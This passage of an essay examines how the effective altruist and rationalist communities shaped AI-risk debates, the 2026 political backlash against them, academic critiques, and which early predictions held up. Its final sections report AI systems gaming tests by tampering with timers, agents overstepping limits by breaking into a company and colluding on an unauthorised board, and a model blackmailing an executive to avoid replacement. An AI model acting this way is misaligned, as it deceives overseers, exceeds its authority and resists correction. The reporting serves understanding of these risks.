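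Burden attributes the growth of research and funding after 2014 to both *Superintelligence* and the success of deep learning, which seems about right. Deep learning developed independently of the effective altruist and rationalist communities, and it would eventually have made the question of AI risk hard to avoid. The communities probably raised the question earlier, supplied much of its vocabulary, and emphasized extinction, where researchers might otherwise have talked mostly about reliability. A rough guess is that they raised it five to ten years earlier.

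### Safety research and the race

Supporters of these communities can point out that by the time AI systems became powerful, the leading companies employed people to make them safe, and researchers had grants, university centres and a list of problems to work on. Several founders had also said publicly that their product might be catastrophic, which is unusual in any industry and makes it harder for them to deny the danger now.

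Critics can cite many of the same facts. Thiel and Tallinn helped fund DeepMind at its start, OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of Google's lead, and Anthropic was founded partly out of dissatisfaction with OpenAI. Each group had a plausible reason to think the technology was coming anyway and would be safer in its own hands. The result was several well-funded companies competing to build what their founders had warned about. Tallinn has acknowledged this about Anthropic, praising its focus on safety but calling the investment a form of proliferation.

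The critic overstates how much the race depended on a few people. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest came from Hinton's university group in Toronto, which had no connection to Yudkowsky. Google had started its own deep learning team in 2011, and it hired Hinton and his students in 2013. Large companies would have spent heavily on AI in any case. But in 2010 very few investors would back a company whose stated goal was general intelligence, and most of those who would had learned of the idea through the same conferences and essays. The communities probably had more effect on the timing and goals of such companies than on whether anyone would build powerful AI.

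Some safety research also sped up AI progress, so we can't simply weigh one against the other. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two short clips of its movements and asking which looked better. They wanted to teach machines goals that nobody can write down, the problem Yudkowsky had described with his burning building. OpenAI later used the same method to train its language models to follow instructions, which was a large part of what made ChatGPT pleasant enough for 100 million people to try it within about two months.

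## Whether the argument's origin counts against it

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and opponents of regulation responded by attacking the movement that had worried about AI first. They could point to real history, including Open Philanthropy's grants and the house Karnofsky once shared with Amodei. That history can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous, but it does affect how much weight to give the people who say it is.

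### The dispute of autumn 2026

The quarrel started on X after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. His post drew more than 100 million views, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, and Democratic politicians, AI executives and safety campaigners quoted it. Right-wing users were the first to suspect that it was part of a plot. In a partisan account, *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material*, the blogger DataRepublican writes that a poster named Kevin Bass traced the money and pointed to non-profits such as METR, which tests AI models. Others who did the same kept coming across the label "effective altruism".

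Days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and the administration joined the criticism. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that by the next day the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Mathur (2026) wrote in *P(doom)* that on 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised and a promise that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) described the effort as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

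David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump and used to be his AI czar, made the most specific charge, that organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation and could make the United States less competitive. Many of these organisations do share funders and staff. But a network can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so Sacks still needed a separate argument that these warnings were wrong.

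A memo then circulated in the White House. It accused effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", Curi and Caputo (2026) reported on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. AFP later called it a White House memo, but its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House.

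The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and called their ties to it "the Anthropic knot". The ties are real, although Dario advised GiveWell and did not found it. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting any of these to him.

The remark about shrimp has some basis. DataRepublican cites research by Rethink Priorities and reads it as giving 32 shrimp the same "moral weight" as one human, but admits that the researchers say they are not setting absolute ratios of worth. A reader who finds even the cautious version absurd has a reason to doubt the movement's ethics. The case for AI risk doesn't depend on that research, because a machine that killed everyone would be a disaster under almost any estimate of a shrimp's moral weight.

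The administration also had practical motives. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that officials feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI shares had lifted. An older grievance was that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for some purposes, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the armed forces into submission. The movement was also an easy target for conservatives because about 70 per cent of its members lean left, according to a 2024 survey.

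The attacks don't seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The summer's hacking incidents may have influenced that figure more than the Pentagon's posts did.

Trump's hostility to Amodei himself soon eased. The two men dined together, and around the signing of a voluntary White House accord on AI on 29 September, Trump said that "Dario has been fantastic". The blogger thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, expected the relationship to flip at least five more times within a year.

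### The movement's answers

Peter Singer replied in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He wrote that he at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He pointed to the movement's charitable record: donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities GiveWell recommends, and GiveWell estimates the money will save over 340,000 lives. He added that Alan Turing had warned about intelligent machines in the 1950s. The charitable record answers the claim that effective altruists don't care about living people, but it isn't evidence about AI. Turing's warning is more relevant because it shows the worry didn't begin with the movement.

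Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He agreed that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but said it would be wrong to equate the two. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader, even if this means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Anthropic's founders have kept their distance from the movement, and Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology."

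Critics on the left dislike the movement for other reasons. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement gives very rich people moral permission to pursue wealth and power, but exempts many ordinary supporters from this criticism. The philosopher Émile Torres, once part of the existential risk research community, calls the movement a dangerous cult. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres warns that Anthropic's sale of shares to the public would bring the movement billions of dollars.

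These accusations conflict. Sacks fears that effective altruists will slow AI down, while Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a reprinted editorial from The Economist, argues that they have probably sped it up by helping to start competing companies. The editorial complains that critics of AI "doomerism" find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", meaning to attack the people rather than their argument. But it also objects that a small group confident in its calculations may come to believe that only its members can be trusted with the technology. That would be a good reason to limit the group's power even if it were right about the danger.

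### Three academic critiques

Scholars had studied the same network before it became a political issue, and more carefully. "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines how this community produces knowledge through career advice, web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions.

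In one thought experiment, a computer science student wants to do good. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums and chooses a career in AI. At work she builds language models, and in her spare time she reads safety papers that other members have posted. At each stage, most of the material she uses to judge whether AI is an existential risk comes from the community that introduced her to the question.

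Prizes can work in a similar way. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of AI risk. The offer was a serious invitation to critics, but the fund chose the question and set the starting probabilities. The fund collapsed along with the exchange before it could award the prize.

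Ahmed and colleagues show that the parts of the field support one another, and the earlier evidence about LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy fits their account. The best reply is that every field has training, meetings, journals and prizes. Cancer researchers also recruit students who already care about cancer. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel groups, including "AI ethics" researchers who study present harms such as bias, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than comparable fields.

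Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Torres wrote a more hostile history in their 2024 paper "The TESCREAL bundle". The acronym, which Mathur dates to 2023, stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace people, institutions and ideas from one movement to the next and argue that the whole bundle descends from early twentieth-century eugenics. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. They also cite a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023.

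Their evidence of overlap is solid for the early years, when Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom all took part in transhumanist circles, but it is weaker on what people believe now. Someone who joined effective altruism to buy malaria nets may not want to redesign the human species, and many people inside the "bundle" want to stop the AI systems that others in it are building.

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that does not depend on the history. They argue that engineers can test a bridge or a drug because they know what it is for, but a system meant to do anything has no such specification, so nobody can test it properly. They conclude that companies should instead build systems with narrow, defined uses. Many people who fear superintelligence would agree with that advice.

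In "Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'" (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then at the University of Antwerp, compared effective altruism's public material with what its core members wrote to one another. She concluded that the movement had worked on two levels from the start, emphasizing global poverty to the public and new recruits, and AI and the transhumanist future among insiders. She described the second agenda as "hidden in plain sight".

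Gleiberman is right that interest in AI was there early, and that newcomers often heard about poverty first. But much of the core agenda was public. In 2013 Muehlhauser listed the far future as one of the movement's four focus areas in a published article, and that year's summit advertised talks on AI alongside talks on charity. Karnofsky, a prominent figure in the movement, was still sceptical of the Singularity Institute then. The strongest evidence that the poverty work wasn't a front for AI is funding, since Robinson says global health has received much more than AI for many years. Gleiberman's quotations can show that some leaders hoped concern about poverty would lead people to AI, but not that they cared about poverty only for that reason.

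### What agreement is worth

Even if all three critiques were entirely correct, a machine could still be dangerous. Whether a system will resist correction depends on the system, not on Huxley's politics. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy.

The argument's origin also matters when someone offers agreement as evidence. Most people can't check the technical argument, so they judge it by how many intelligent people accept it. That is reasonable only if those people reached their conclusions at least partly on their own.

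Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then learns that a well-informed person believes it, and considers this judgement good enough to double the odds. If ten people have judged independently, the odds double ten times:

*2¹⁰ = 1,024*

The claim now has odds of about 10 to 1 in its favour, or a probability of 91 per cent. If the other nine people adopted the first person's opinion, there is only one judgement, so the odds double only once and the probability is 2 per cent.

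Real groups fall between these extremes. If the errors of *n* people have a correlation of *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), and the errors follow a bell curve, agreement among them is worth as much as the agreement of this many independent people:

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

| Correlation between errors | Effective number among ten people | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from 1% |
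|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the agreement's value as evidence. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who worry about AI, but it is surely well above zero. Many of them read the same essays, took advice from the same organisation and applied to the same funder. People with similar backgrounds may also share blind spots, and the 2024 survey found that members of the movement were 68.8 per cent male and 75 per cent white, with an average age of 32.4.

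The calculation gives no weight to a borrowed opinion, which is a little too harsh. If ten mathematicians read the same proof and none finds a mistake, that is evidence that it contains no obvious one. But this holds only if they looked hard and would have reported a mistake. A young researcher who depends on the community for a job, a grant and most of his friends has reasons not to look for a flaw in the argument that would make his work pointless.

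Agreement among sceptics should be discounted in the same way. For years outsiders treated computer scientists' silence about AI risk as hundreds of independent judgements, although most of the researchers Karnofsky consulted had not thought much about it. Dylan Matthews, who criticised the cause in 2015 and now works for Coefficient Giving, has since written that he relied on a similar inference. He assumed that governments, insurers and mainstream scientists would be responding if the matter were so important. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed. Officials who repeat an administration's slogan also add very little evidence beyond the first official's statement.

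### What insularity cost

A closed group can still correct itself if outsiders examine its work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field got too little outside scrutiny. It reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on "transformative AI" since January 2024, and that a small circle of donors with similar views pays for much of the training of new researchers. Transformer is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, so its criticism comes from within the network.

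Many researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site that grew out of it. To join the Alignment Forum, an author must win "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding ordinary machine learning conferences: they were busy, they didn't know how to write conference papers, and "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me".

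Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, keep reinventing existing methods because they don't follow the mainstream literature. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for this research misguided and attributes it partly to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. If he is right, those few people's preferences helped steer money and talent to a fashionable method.

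Another problem may be exaggerated findings. "Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 paper, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts to teach language to apes about fifty years ago. The trainers were fond of their animals and tended to read meaning into ambiguous signs. The paper warns that a small group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may make the same mistake. It treats the danger as serious and calls for stricter experiments, with proper comparison groups and less reliance on striking anecdotes.

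Defenders of this system mostly point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in his field is like three years elsewhere. Overworked reviewers have also started handing papers to ChatGPT. Academics are partly responsible for the isolation, since until quite recently most of them considered the subject "very fringe", in Krueger's words. People whom universities would not take seriously had to build an alternative. That explains how the field became insular, but it doesn't make its results more reliable.

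### Criticism from inside

Some of the most useful objections came from people who shared the community's aims. In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a talk called "How sure are we about this AI stuff?" at an effective altruism conference in London. He accepted that AI would probably change the world greatly, but pointed out that this doesn't make it the best thing to work on. The industrial revolution also changed the world, but someone who foresaw it in the 1780s might have had no way to improve how it turned out centuries later.

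Garfinkel argued that to justify giving AI priority, people need a reason to think that actions now will have lasting effects. The risk of a catastrophic accident could be one, but he found that the case for it rested heavily on abstract thought experiments and loosely defined terms. Some researchers had moved on from Bostrom's version to newer arguments that nobody had written up in comparable detail. Garfinkel wanted the community to examine its reasons as carefully as the size of its commitment required, though he didn't ask anyone to stop working on AI.

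The community gave him a platform and he kept a good reputation there, which is to its credit. But the talk came two years after Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority and more than a year after its grant to OpenAI. People had committed their careers and a lot of money before anyone in the community had done much of this checking in public.

In a 2022 essay on the EA Forum, Garfinkel also questioned how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, and listed several of Yudkowsky's dramatic forecasts that had failed. In 2001, for instance, Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Readers objected that Garfinkel had picked out the failed forecasts, and that Yudkowsky was about 21 at the time and had since disowned those views. The objection has some merit, but anyone who cites Yudkowsky's early foresight should also count his early mistakes.

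### Predictions that later evidence supports

The communities were right that AI might improve very quickly. In a 2026 open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander recalls their 2022 argument about a question that older language models got wrong: if someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, how many are there? Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, while Pinker doubted it. The next generation solved them easily, and later models did research mathematics. Alexander was attacking an opponent and had every reason to choose Pinker's worst moments, but he was right about the direction of progress.

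Someone who forecasts AI progress accurately may still be wrong about its dangers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to forecast both. On average the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. When the institute checked the early results, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how much long-term danger they saw in AI.

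A second well-supported claim is that AI systems will satisfy the letter of a goal but miss its purpose. In June 2025 METR described tests in which OpenAI's o3 model had to make programs run faster. In some runs it tampered with the timer to make a slow program appear fast. METR found similar cheating in about 30 per cent of o3's attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1 per cent on a broader set. When METR asked the model afterwards whether its users would have wanted this, it answered no. So the cheating wasn't a failure of understanding, which is what Yudkowsky's old stories about badly worded wishes had mostly illustrated.

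Systems have also acted outside the limits that people set for them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into a real company, Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

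The agents had been assigned to hack, so their skill at it was no surprise. Their choice of a target nobody had given them matters more. The evidence also doesn't depend much on the community's own testimony. METR has close ties to effective altruism, but Hugging Face didn't need a view about superintelligence to report a break-in, and it disclosed this one before OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible.

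Instrumental convergence has weaker support. In June 2025 Anthropic tested sixteen models from several companies by having each manage the email at a fictional firm. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. In one version Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, and said they knew of no such case in real use. A model may also have been repeating a familiar plot from fiction. The result shows that a system can resort to blackmail to avoid replacement, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

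These events don't raise the probability of extinction by as much as supporters sometimes suggest. Suppose a believer in the argument had thought it 90 per cent likely that AI systems would game their objectives by 2026, and a sceptic who sees AI as ordinary faulty software had thought it 60 per cent likely. When it happens, the odds of the believer's view over the sceptic's rise by a factor of only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). Hindustan Times is right that recent incidents resemble scenarios from old blogs, but those blogs contained many scenarios, and people remember the ones that came true.

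### Predictions that fared badly or remain open

The early predictions that have held up worst are that one small project would leap ahead in secret and that designers would first have to write out human values in mathematics. Yudkowsky also expected little from the neural networks that now dominate the field. These errors concern how powerful AI would arrive, so they don't refute the claim that it could be dangerous, but they are a reason not to rely on the early authors for details.

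Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it is strong enough to win, is harder to assess. The systems of 2025 and 2026 misbehaved while they were still weak, and their makers noticed, so companies and governments got warnings that the early writers feared might never come. A defender can reply that people catch only the systems that hide their aims badly, and that one that hid them well would go unnoticed. This may be true, but then both good and bad behaviour fit the theory, so neither is strong evidence for it.

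Nobody has directly tested the central claim that advanced AI is an existential risk, because no system has had the necessary abilities. If one did and the claim were correct, nobody would survive to record the result. People can only test parts of the claim, such as whether AI can speed up AI research enough for people to lose control of AI. That part may get a clearer answer soon, because AI companies now measure how much of their research their own systems do.
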